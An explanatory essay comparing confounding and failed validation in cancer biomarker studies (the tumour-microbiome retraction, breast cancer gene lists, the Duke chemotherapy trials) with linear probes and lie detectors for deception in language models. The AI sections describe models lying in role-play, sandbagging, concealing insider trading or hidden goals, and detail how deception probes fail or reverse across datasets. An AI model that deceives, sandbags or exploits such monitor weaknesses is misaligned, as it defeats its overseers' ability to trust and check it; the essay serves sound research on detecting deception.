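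A simplified case shows the danger. Suppose one centre sequences only adrenal tumours and another only lung tumours, and a technical difference makes the values for some virus one unit lower at the first centre. The gap between the centres is also the gap between the cancers, so no calculation can determine which caused it. Treating the gap as technical removes any real difference between the cancers, while treating it as biological leaves the technical difference in the data, where it looks like a property of adrenal tumours. When the centres share a few cancer types, the adjustment can estimate the centres' effects from those types, but it then has to apply the estimates to types that only one centre handled. An error in the estimate shifts all the samples of such a type together.

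Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, argued that zeros can become predictive without any leak of label information. They used a common transformation that handles each sample separately and never uses the labels. It adds a tiny number *c* to every microbe's share of the sample, so that zeros have a logarithm, and divides by *g*, the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample. A microbe that is absent therefore gets the value

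log(*c* / *g*)

which depends entirely on the other microbes. In their simulation, *c* was one millionth, and *g* was typically 0.018 in one class and 0.0009 in the other. The absent microbe's value was about −9.8 in the first class and −6.8 in the second, which separated them perfectly. On the real data, the same transformation produced a link with cancer for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had used as examples.

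In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) wrote for the reanalysis team that this criticism misstated the team's argument, which rested on both errors. The reply stood by all the team's findings. Austin and Korem are right that predictive zeros alone don't prove that the labels leaked. But they do not defend the original findings, and their explanation does not show that those findings were sound. Their explanation requires the overall mix of microbes to differ between cancers. Here the mix came from counts made up largely of misidentified human DNA, and the samples came from centres that handled different cancers. A classifier that used the mix could therefore still have been recognizing the centre.

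In February 2024 the original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, but Nature's reviewers were not persuaded. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the journal retracted the original paper that June with all its authors' agreement, after 610 citations. At least a dozen studies had reused the data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these, which predicted survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

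Some microbes were still detected after the corrections. Zhu and colleagues note that human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancer, remains the most abundant microbe in cervical tumours when researchers use better databases and methods.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

The prompt that produced an example is a probe's closest equivalent of a laboratory batch. Researchers need responses they can label as deceptive, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to deceive. The instruction then predicts the label, much as the day of the week did in the laboratory.

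In an extreme case described by von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, a method adapted from Zou and colleagues. They labelled the first set honest and the second deceptive. Because the responses in both sets were identical, the probe could learn only from the instruction and its effects on the model. Those effects might include a real intention to deceive, but the training data doesn't require the probe to use it.

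The four combinations of instruction and answer are not equally easy to collect:

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction to lie** | Ordinary conversation | Spontaneous lies, which are rare and hard to label |
| **Instruction to lie** | True answers that researchers insert themselves | Instructed lies, which are easy to produce |

A training set with only ordinary true answers and instructed lies can't separate lying from being told to lie. A model that lies on request is also obeying its user, while one that deceives its developer without being asked is probably disobeying. If a probe trained on instructed lies relies partly on signs of obedience, it could misclassify spontaneous lies.

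The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested fit this pattern, as they did much worse on models fine-tuned to conceal something than on prompted lies. But the missing instruction may not be the only reason. Fine-tuned lies are not fully spontaneous either, since the researchers trained the models to tell them.

A mismatch between training and use can also cause false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide which of a model's responses an expensive reviewer should check. When they trained the probe on a different dataset from the one it monitored, it could flag an impractically large share of truthful responses. They also tried replacing pre-written lies with lies from the model they were training, in case a model represents its own lies differently from text it reads. They got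 a verified pair of true and deceptive answers for about 90% of the prompts, but they still had to prompt the model to deceive.

### Testing probes on role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. They asked three models yes-or-no questions, which the models answered truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a false answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default, even if the character would have believed it. Someone who thinks an actor isn't lying might not blame a probe for missing these answers, but the answers would still mislead a user who believed them.

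In this form, the test has the same flaw as the ovarian data, because a probe could get every label right by detecting which system prompt was used. The researchers therefore made a second version in which the true and false answers both follow the same character's prompt, as though the model had written both in character.

They also built three smaller tests that each set truth against one possible confounder. Models trained to be honest usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones. For the likelihood test, the researchers reversed this by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers. In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. In the compliance test, the prompt contains a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to put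 the answer in square brackets. The probe has to rate a correct answer that breaks the rule, (13), above a wrong one that follows it, [11].

The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one. An AUROC near 0 means the probe consistently scored false answers as more truthful than correct ones.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
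|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
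| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the prompts differ by label, the five earlier probes look about equally good. When the prompt can no longer be used to predict the label, the probe trained on instructions falls from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The probe trained on Cundy and Gleave's data hardly changes, because that data includes both true and false replies to the same prompt, so the prompt was already useless for predicting the label during training.

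That probe still had the worst compliance score, rating the correct answer as more truthful only about 3% of the time. Balancing the prompts had protected it against one confounder but not another. All but one of the other earlier probes also did worse than chance on compliance. The exception tended to rate answers the wrong way round, so it scored 0.956 on compliance but only 0.196 on the original character responses.

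The bracket test is artificial, and failing it doesn't show how often a probe would fail in practice. Truth also conflicts with compliance in the shared-prompt test, since a true answer is out of character for a flat-earther, yet the probe that scored 0.032 on the bracket test scored 0.901 on this one. However, the model would not normally have written the inserted true answers in character, so a probe may react to their being out of place.

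Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions that the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. They inserted both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question and labelled each answer true or false. In these examples, the true answer was the disobedient and improbable one, so a probe that relied on obedience or probability would have made mistakes during training. As the researchers acknowledge, its perfect scores on the three small tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data with these confounders in mind. Its score of 0.976 with shared prompts is better evidence, since the probe had not trained on any characters. Its AUROC also stayed at 0.900 or above on two Gemma models.

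### Changes of style

Style can also be a confounder if the honest and deceptive examples in a dataset differ in tone or format. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studied probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the researchers tested them on eight stylistic variations of the text. New probes trained on varied styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

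Training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection of deception in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter models. A linear probe could therefore still tell the classes apart from the activations that the restyled text produced, and the first probes had failed because their training data was too narrow. Probes had also seemed to become more fragile as models grew, but the recovery at both sizes means this trend doesn't show that larger models represent deception in a way linear probes can't read.

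Varying the style can only remove confounders that vary with the style. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to deceive, the instruction is there whether the text is formal, chatty or full of bullet points. A probe that detects the instruction would score well on new styles too, so a score of 0.98 could come from that probe or from one that detects deception. The same problem arises if topic, length or the model's obedience stays linked to the label in every style.

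The researchers also checked a confounder that can be measured directly: the model's uncertainty about the next word, or entropy. If models are less certain when they deceive, a probe might be responding to that uncertainty. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could explain changed the AUROC by no more than 0.004, so the probes were not detecting uncertainty, at least on that data.

### Designing confounders out

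The most reliable remedy is to break the link between the confounder and the label before collecting the data. A laboratory can run equal numbers of cancer and healthy samples each day, in random order. A probe researcher can write an honest and a deceptive version of every scenario in every template. Each template then has as many honest examples as deceptive ones, so recognizing the template doesn't help predict the label. Assigning templates at random achieves this balance only on average, so with a handful of templates it is safer to balance them exactly and randomize everything else, such as names, topics and the order of the options.

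Correcting the data afterwards works less well and, as the microbiome study shows, can make matters worse. It requires each batch to contain samples from both classes. When all the controls are processed before all the cancer samples, this condition isn't met, and the researchers have to run the experiment again.

They can still use a small overlap as a test. In the earlier example, the day and the diagnosis disagree for 20 of the 200 samples, which are the cancers run on Tuesday and the healthy samples run on Monday. A classifier that recognizes only the day gets all 20 wrong. One that detects cancer with 90% accuracy, whatever the day, gets about 18 right. Both are 90% accurate overall, so telling them apart requires scoring the 20 samples separately. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests do the same for probes, using only examples where truth and the confounder disagree.

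Baggerly and colleagues' use of the noisy readings suggests another check, which is to train a classifier on measurements that should contain no signal. For a probe, these could be the activations at the end of the prompt, before the response begins. If a probe can predict the label from those activations, something in the prompt may reveal the label. Whether the model will lie might also be determined before it starts writing, but when the two classes have different prompts, the prompt is the simpler explanation.

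Probe researchers can use these remedies more freely than cancer researchers can. A probe researcher can rewrite a prompt and leave the rest of an example alone, or insert a true answer where the model would have lied. Cancer researchers can't assign cancer to patients to balance a dataset, and if a clinic has stored its cancer samples ten years longer than its healthy ones, measuring the samples in random order won't remove the effects of storage. But spontaneous lies remain hard to collect, because any method of producing them on demand might introduce its own confounder.

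Researchers also have to think of a confounder before they can balance it or test for it. On Gemma 4, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" scored nearly perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' small tests. When the true and false answers shared a character's prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, and the researchers concluded that there were probably other confounders they had not identified.

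## Failure on independent datasets

Researchers can only balance the confounders they have thought of, so they also need to test a classifier on data collected in a different way. An unnoticed confounder may be absent from the new data or correlate with the label in the opposite direction, and the classifier's accuracy then drops. Gene signatures and probes that did well on held-out examples have often done much worse on a new dataset.

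### What a random split leaves unchanged

When researchers at a hospital randomly set aside a third of their patients for testing, those patients have a lot in common with the rest. The same doctors decided who entered the study, the same laboratory processed the tissue, and the same rule defined a relapse. The test therefore measures how well a signature would do on more patients from that hospital. Another hospital might treat older patients or store its samples differently, and this test can't show how much those differences would matter.

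A classifier can be tested by leaving out a whole hospital's cohort instead of a random group of patients. *Blood-based identification of non-responders to anti-TNF therapy in rheumatoid arthritis* did this with four cohorts totalling 116 patients, each time training a classifier on three cohorts and testing it on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.71, about the same as in ordinary cross-validation. But the four results were 0.82, 0.90, 0.57 and 0.57, and the last two were not significantly better than guessing. Some of this spread must be chance, since the cohorts were small. Still, the average would be a poor guide for a doctor whose patients resembled those in the last two cohorts.

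### Re-splitting the seven largest studies

Even within one dataset, the error rate from a single random split can be misleading. In the early cancer studies, researchers usually chose genes on one training set and reported the errors on one validation set. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, repeated this step on many random splits of the data from the seven largest studies of cancer outcome. For each training-set size, they drew 500 training sets, each with equal numbers of patients from the two outcome groups. In each set, they kept the 50 genes most correlated with the outcome, then assigned each remaining patient to the group whose average profile was closer to the patient's own.

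The published results were too optimistic. In five of the seven studies, the classifiers did no better than chance by the team's criterion, which required the error rate to stay below 50% in about 95% of the splits. The chosen genes also depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. In all but one study, the error rate fell as the training set grew, which suggests that many of the studies were too small.

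Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2009), in *Factors Influencing the Statistical Power of Complex Data Analysis Protocols*, argued that the criterion was too strict and the method too weak to detect real signals. Training on equal numbers of each outcome can leave very few patients with the rarer outcome for testing. For example, 32 of the 233 patients in a leukaemia study relapsed. A balanced training set of 60 uses 30 of them, leaving two among the 173 test patients. Error rates measured on such test sets vary widely, so the error rate will reach 50% on some splits even if the classifier is useful.

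Aliferis and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated data with a moderate signal. Their method averaged the AUROC over repeated cross-validation and compared it with results from shuffled labels. It detected the signal 93% of the time, while the earlier method detected it at most 30% of the time. They then found a significant signal in six of the seven real datasets, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.76.

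The 2005 paper therefore does not show that gene expression could not predict outcome in five of the seven studies. But the signals were weak, and both teams re-split the original datasets, so neither showed how well the signatures would work on other datasets. In *Microarrays and molecular research*, a commentary on the 2005 paper, Ioannidis (2005) called for validation by several completely independent teams. He warned that a team validating its own signature may consciously or unconsciously pick the combination of data and analysis that performs best. Aliferis and colleagues thought one independent dataset was enough if the method was sound and the patients came from the same population. When a test moves to another hospital, however, the patients often come from a different population.

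### Why gene lists change

By 2004, several groups had published lists of genes that predicted the course of breast cancer, but the lists had few genes in common. Two of them, with 456 and 231 genes, shared only 17. Differences in patients, chips and statistical methods might have explained this. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) removed those differences by using one dataset and one method. They took 96 of the patients whose data van 't Veer and colleagues had used to derive the 70-gene signature, and ranked 5,852 genes by correlation with survival, as that group had done.

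They repeatedly chose 77 of the 96 patients and listed the top 70 genes. Two such lists shared only about 34 genes on average, although any two groups had at least 58 patients in common. To imitate separate groups of patients, they then used bootstrapping, which draws patients at random and allows the same patient to appear more than once. The average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists of 70 from 5,852 genes would share about one, so the lists reflected a real signal, but most of each list depended on which patients were sampled.

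This happens because many genes are about equally informative. About 1,200 genes were related to survival, and the correlations of the significant ones were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation varies by about 0.1 from sample to sample, so a gene can easily move from 0.35 to 0.45 and pass hundreds of others in the ranking.

Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2007), in *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, found the same instability in nearly the same data. They drew 500 random groups of 78 patients from 97 and listed the top 50 genes for each group. 564 genes appeared on at least one list. Only 14 of the 70 genes in the published signature appeared on more than half of the lists, along with ten genes that were not in the signature.

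Gene lists become more stable as studies include more patients, but only slowly. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006) that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to typically share half their genes. Most studies at the time had between a few dozen and a few hundred.

### Different lists can give the same predictions

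An unstable gene list can still give stable predictions. If two genes rise and fall together, a signature can use either one and classify most patients the same way. Ein-Dor and colleagues built more classifiers from genes lower in their ranking, starting with those ranked 71 to 140. They found seven other sets of 70 genes that predicted outcome as well as the top 70, including the set of genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated this with 1,000 different splits into training and test patients, more than 70% of the training sets gave at least one alternative as good as the top 70.

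Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets with 1,372 patients to measure the stability of both gene selection and predictions. Signatures developed from different random samples of 100 patients shared only 1.3% of their top 100 genes on average. With 600 patients, they still shared only 17%, and some of that overlap arose because the samples had patients in common. Predictions became consistent with far fewer patients. Two signatures trained on 100 patients each gave the same prediction for 83% of test patients, and with 200 patients each, for 91%.

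Signatures can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, however. With 500 training patients, two signatures agreed for about 97% of test patients, but the lowest average error rate was still about 35%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the signatures mostly misclassified the same patients. With 200 training patients, Kim reduced the error rate by about three percentage points by using only tumours with the oestrogen receptor, so mixing different diseases may have caused some of the errors.

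Whether the list's instability matters depends on how researchers use it. Ein-Dor and colleagues warned against treating the 70 genes as the main candidates for new drugs, because hundreds of other genes were similarly good candidates. Probe researchers risk the same mistake when they interpret the features with the largest weights as the model's "deception features". An operator who only wants to be alerted to deception can ignore the weights if the predictions are accurate.

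But two probes that make the same predictions on one dataset may make different predictions on another. Suppose one probe detects hesitant wording and the other detects false content. If the hesitant answers in the training data are exactly the false ones, both probes will flag the same responses. When a model gives a false answer confidently, only the second probe will flag it.

### The 70-gene signature on new patients

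A later study tested the 70-gene signature, a fixed classifier, on 295 patients, but 61 of them had been in the first study. Michiels and colleagues looked only at the 180 new patients whose condition after five years was known. They also reported results from another study of 307 patients. The table compares both sets of results with the first study's results for patients whose cancer did not spread.

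| Patients | Share of relapsing patients classified as high risk | Share of other patients classified as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, genes selected once on all patients | – | 73% |
| Original study, full cross-validation | – | 59% |
| 180 new patients | 93% | 53% |
| 307 further patients | 90% | 42% |

The signature still identified most of the patients who relapsed, but it also classified about half or more of those who did not as high risk. Full cross-validation had forecast the result in the first group of new patients reasonably well, given that the 95% confidence interval for the 53% was 44% to 61%. The result in the second group was clearly worse than forecast. Correcting selection bias had removed much, but not all, of the original overestimate of performance.

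In another attempt to validate the signature, researchers measured 60 of the genes with a different technique and used a new formula and threshold. As Michiels and colleagues point out, they were no longer testing the original rule. If the signature had failed this test, nobody could have said whether the new patients or the changes in method were responsible.

### Moving probes between deception datasets

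In August 2026, a researcher tested whether deception probes transfer between three datasets from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The first contained 84 honest and 203 deceptive role-playing dialogues. The second contained 171 reports from a simulated trader who might conceal insider trading. The third contained 932 answers to multiple-choice questions and tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses.

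The researcher ran these responses through five smaller Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a probe for each model on each dataset. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Testing each probe on the other two datasets gave 30 results, with an average of 0.468. All five probes trained on role-playing scored well below 0.5 on sandbagging, between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 results averaged only 0.52.

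Similarly, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that AUROC could drop to 0.147 when a probe moved between datasets.

The probes had probably learned something specific to each dataset. On sandbagging, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.99 to 1.00 even for the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters. An easy cue in the multiple-choice answers is a more likely explanation than a nearly perfect representation of sandbagging in a model that small.

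The small models also processed responses that a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, had written. A response that was deceptive when Llama-3.3-70B wrote it might be just another model's text to a small model, so the test provides little evidence about how probes detect a model's own deception. It also does not contradict Apollo's results, because Apollo's probe used the 70B model's own activations. That probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

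### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.157 means that the probe scores a randomly chosen honest response higher than a randomly chosen deceptive one 84% of the time. A useless probe can fall below 0.5 by chance on a small test set, but with 512 honest and 420 deceptive responses, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.019, which puts 0.157 18 standard errors below 0.5. The probe is detecting a real difference between the two classes, but it tends to score honest responses as more deceptive.

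This can happen when a confounder reverses. For example, if liars in the role-playing dialogues give longer answers than honest characters, a probe may learn to treat length as a sign of deception. If honest answers are longer in the next dataset, that probe will rank them as more deceptive than the lies. Most of the 18 readings that one group chose in the ovarian cancer data reversed in this way between datasets.

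A reversed probe is worse than a useless one because it directs the operator's attention to the honest responses. Multiplying the scores by −1 would have raised the five sandbagging AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84. But the operator would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know the scores were reversed, and the same change would make the probe fail on the role-playing data. An average AUROC near 0.5 can also result from a mix of useful and reversed probes, so researchers should report each transfer separately.

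### Lie detectors trained on many examples

Detectors other than linear probes also fail to transfer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the training programme MATS. The examples came from 12 settings designed to make models lie, for instance by giving them a reason to hide an ability or to agree with a user's mistake.

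The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models, by training a small set of additional weights, to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied. Because these detectors were not linear probes, the experiment is evidence about learned lie detectors in general rather than a direct test of probes.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half. Each training run used about 5,000 examples, a small part of the full collection. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and training for longer didn't close the gap.

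How well a detector transferred depended mostly on how similar the lies looked. Detectors for one form of flattery worked on others, and a detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters also worked fairly well when models pretended to be bad at chess. But detectors trained on other types of lie almost never detected models hiding their abilities (sandbagging). Unreliable labels may explain some of these failures, since the researchers found it hard to decide what counted as a lie.

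More examples of the same kind also can't show how a detector will do on a new kind. Suppose its AUROC varies between settings with a standard deviation of τ, and *s* is the standard error of the measurement within each setting. If the researchers test it on *K* settings, the standard error of its average AUROC is

√( (τ² + *s*²) / *K* )

If results vary across six settings with a standard deviation of τ = 0.15, and each is measured with a standard error of *s* = 0.02, the standard error of their average is about 0.062. Collecting unlimited examples in each setting would reduce *s* to zero but lower the standard error of the average only to 0.061. Doubling the number of settings instead would lower it to 0.044. Even if researchers knew the average perfectly, the result in the next setting would typically differ from it by about 0.15.

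Training on more kinds of lie doesn't necessarily produce a better detector. Hopkins and colleagues combined datasets to make the training data more varied and found no improvement on new kinds of lie. But Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 families of transcripts, and these worked on several models fine-tuned to conceal a goal. The two projects used different detectors, data and tests, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results was due to variety in the training data.

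Some models did well without special training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it whether its responses contained lies. A developer should therefore compare a trained detector with a strong model that is only asked a question.

### Selecting components that transfer

A probe may fail on a new dataset even though the activations contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on Apollo's role-playing data and tested them on the trader's reports and the sandbagging data. A probe that used all 4,096 coordinates had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. The August test got 0.157 with the same model and the same pair of datasets, but it read an earlier layer and treated ambiguous labels differently. A single transfer result can therefore depend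 heavily on such choices.

The researchers then reduced each activation to the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data. Probes trained on the new datasets did well using only these components, so the components contained the information needed to classify the new data, but the probes trained on role-playing had weighted them incorrectly.

To find out whether role-playing data could produce a better probe, they searched for a useful subset of the components. They started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset, but still fitted the weights on the role-playing data. In a second approach, which used no data from the new datasets, they showed GPT-5-mini the text that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. They did this twice and kept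 the 19 components that got the highest rating both times.

| Probe | Trader's reports | Sandbagging | Used labels from the new dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 | No |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 | No |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by search | 0.929 | 0.832 | Yes, to choose components |
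| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 | Yes, to fit the weights |

The search shows that a good probe existed, but not that anyone could find it without labelled examples of the new kind of deception. The researchers tested the probe on examples they had not used in the search, which avoids ordinary selection bias, but they describe the result as an upper limit. The GPT-5-mini result is closer to what a developer could achieve in practice. The improvement was large for the trader's reports and small for sandbagging.

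Even this approach had an advantage, because the researchers used the layer that had transferred best between datasets in earlier work. The baseline had the same advantage, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the improvement. But the experiment covers only one model and one training dataset.

GPT-5-mini's descriptions of the components suggest why some transferred better than others. One component that the search picked for both datasets contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Another, which the ordinary probe relied on heavily, seemed to reflect cues such as an explicit "No" at the start of an answer. The researchers did not test these interpretations by changing the probed model's activations.

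### Choosing instructions to suit the lie

Another way to improve transfer is to change the instructions used to create the training data. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. As in Apollo's method, each training example was a factual statement that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The wording of these instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

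The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and choosing the best new probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK questions about facts the model knew, where instructions about lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

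But the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset by running all of them on it and reporting the highest score. The average of 0.797 therefore overestimates what a developer would get on a new dataset. With 16 attempts per dataset, it is also unsurprising that at least one probe beat the standard one each time.

Luck cannot explain all of the gains. On the MASK dataset, which had about 200 responses, the best of 16 independent, useless probes would average only about 0.57, well below 0.697. On the smallest dataset, with 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, the best useless probe would average 0.64, so a modest improvement there is weak evidence of a real gain.

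In a fairer comparison, Natarajan and colleagues chose a single probe using 150 examples from three of the datasets, then tested it on all ten with those examples removed. It did better than the standard probe but worse than the probes chosen separately for each dataset. Better instructions therefore seem to help even when they are the same for every dataset, but by less than the headline figure.

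### Whether deception has one general direction

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build separate probes for the kinds of deception that worry them most, instead of looking for a universal detector. Different instructions worked best on different datasets, and grouping the 16 probes by their scores gave four groups, one with only a single probe. These results are reasonable evidence that no one pair of instructions is best for every dataset. They are weaker evidence that the model has several separate representations of deception because, as the researchers acknowledge, the instructions also differ in ways unrelated to the type of lie.

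The components that transferred also differed between the three test datasets, in the third of which the trader is asked directly about its conduct. The search chose five components for more than one dataset, but none for all three. As with gene lists, a small overlap doesn't prove that the datasets need different probes, since another set of components might have worked equally well. The 19 components that GPT-5-mini chose were the same for every test and improved the results on all three, so the datasets may have something in common.

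Finding one direction that works on every known dataset wouldn't settle the question either. Apollo's role-playing data and the three test datasets contain only 1,229 clearly labelled responses in total, and a linear rule with 4,096 coordinates could almost certainly fit them all even if the labels were random. It would be more convincing to train the probe on some kinds of deception and test it on kinds that weren't used to choose its weights, layer or instructions.

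Larger models may have a more general representation. Apollo's probe, trained with the standard instructions, scored above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging in Llama-3.3-70B. With the same instructions, Natarajan and colleagues got 0.518 on sandbagging in Gemma-2-9B. But each model wrote its own responses, and the models differ in more than size, so we can't tell from these results whether size is the reason.

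A developer who builds specialized probes instead has to know in advance which kinds of deception to look for.

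## Mislabelled samples, stand-in systems and the Duke cancer trials

A test on new data is informative only if the data are labelled correctly. Researchers at Duke University reported that their gene signatures had passed several such tests, but many of the labels used in those tests were wrong. Doctors used the signatures to choose chemotherapy for more than a hundred patients.

### Predicting patients' responses from cells in a dish

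A chemotherapy drug helps some patients and not others, and doctors usually learn whom it helps only by giving it. Researchers can't try every drug on a patient, so they try them on cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) maintains a panel of 60 lines from nine types of tumour. To test a drug, a laboratory puts cells from one line into six wells, treats five of them with decreasing doses, each a tenth of the one before, and leaves the sixth untreated. The dose that halves the cells' growth measures how sensitive the line is.

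In late 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke described in Nature Medicine how to turn these public measurements into a test for patients:

1. For a given drug, pick the cell lines that are most sensitive to it and those that are most resistant.
2. Find the genes whose expression differs most between the two groups.
3. Build a classifier from those genes and apply it to a patient's tumour.

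They reported success with seven common drugs. Baggerly and Coombes counted 212 papers that had cited the work by August 2009 (*Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, 2009).

### Early objections and three trials

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two of the statisticians who had re-examined the ovarian cancer blood test, first wrote to the Duke team in November 2006. Their colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method, but the two statisticians could not reproduce its results. A year later, they and Jing Wang published a letter in Nature Medicine that identified errors in the gene lists and figures, and objected that the Duke team had combined training and test data when building its classifiers. Potti and Nevins acknowledged some errors but said the method had since worked on new datasets. According to the Institute of Medicine, they described nearly all the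 errors as clerical.

Meanwhile, Duke opened three trials in which the signatures determined which drugs patients received.

| Patients | Opened | Signatures used to choose treatment | What the Duke team had reported testing them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | 2007 | Cisplatin | Ovarian cancer cell lines and tumours |
| Early lung cancer | 2007 | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | 17 lung cancer cell lines for pemetrexed; no published test for vinorelbine |
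| Early breast cancer | 2008 | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | Cell lines, and samples from patients with several cancers |

In March 2008, Potti wrote in a grant application that it was probably "a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed signature to sort patients. The trial that used the signature to choose patients' treatment had been open since October 2007.

That spring a medical student in Potti's laboratory, Bradford Perez, warned Duke's deans about the work. Goldberg (2015) published Perez's memo and emails in *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab*. Perez wrote that the laboratory removed poorly fitting samples from its cross-validation figures, then presented the rest as evidence that a predictor worked. He had also asked Potti whether choosing genes in advance biased the results. Potti replied that it did, but that this didn't matter if the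 validation was strong. When Perez pointed out that some predictors had never been validated, Potti said that the method had been validated. The deans sent Perez to Nevins, Potti's collaborator and mentor.

The trials enrolled 117 patients by Goldberg's count, while the Institute of Medicine's figures for the three trials add up to 127.

### Reconstructing the doxorubicin data

The published descriptions were too vague for anyone to repeat the analysis, so Baggerly and Coombes inferred what the Duke team had done from the numbers it had released. They call this forensic bioinformatics. They estimated that the work took them about 1,500 hours, according to The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research.

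The doxorubicin results first aroused suspicion because the numbers of sensitive and resistant patients did not match those in the cited data. Potti and colleagues reported 122 test patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The leukaemia data they cited also covered 122 patients, but 94 were sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 were resistant.

In response, the Duke team posted a file with 144 columns of numbers, one for each of 22 cell lines and 122 patient samples. Neither the columns nor the genes had names. Baggerly and Coombes worked out that the team had taken logarithms, rescaled each gene to mean zero and unit variance, undone the logarithms and rounded to two decimal places. They did the same to the public measurements for the 22 cell lines in the original paper, and all 8,958 genes in the file matched exactly. This let them identify the cell lines and see that the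 training labels were reversed. The lines labelled sensitive included NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

A signature trained on reversed labels can still appear to work if the test labels are reversed too. If training on correct labels would have given an AUROC of 0.8, reversing them flips the sign of every score, so the AUROC is 0.2 on correct test labels and 0.8 on reversed ones. A doctor who trusted this signature would give doxorubicin to the patients least likely to benefit.

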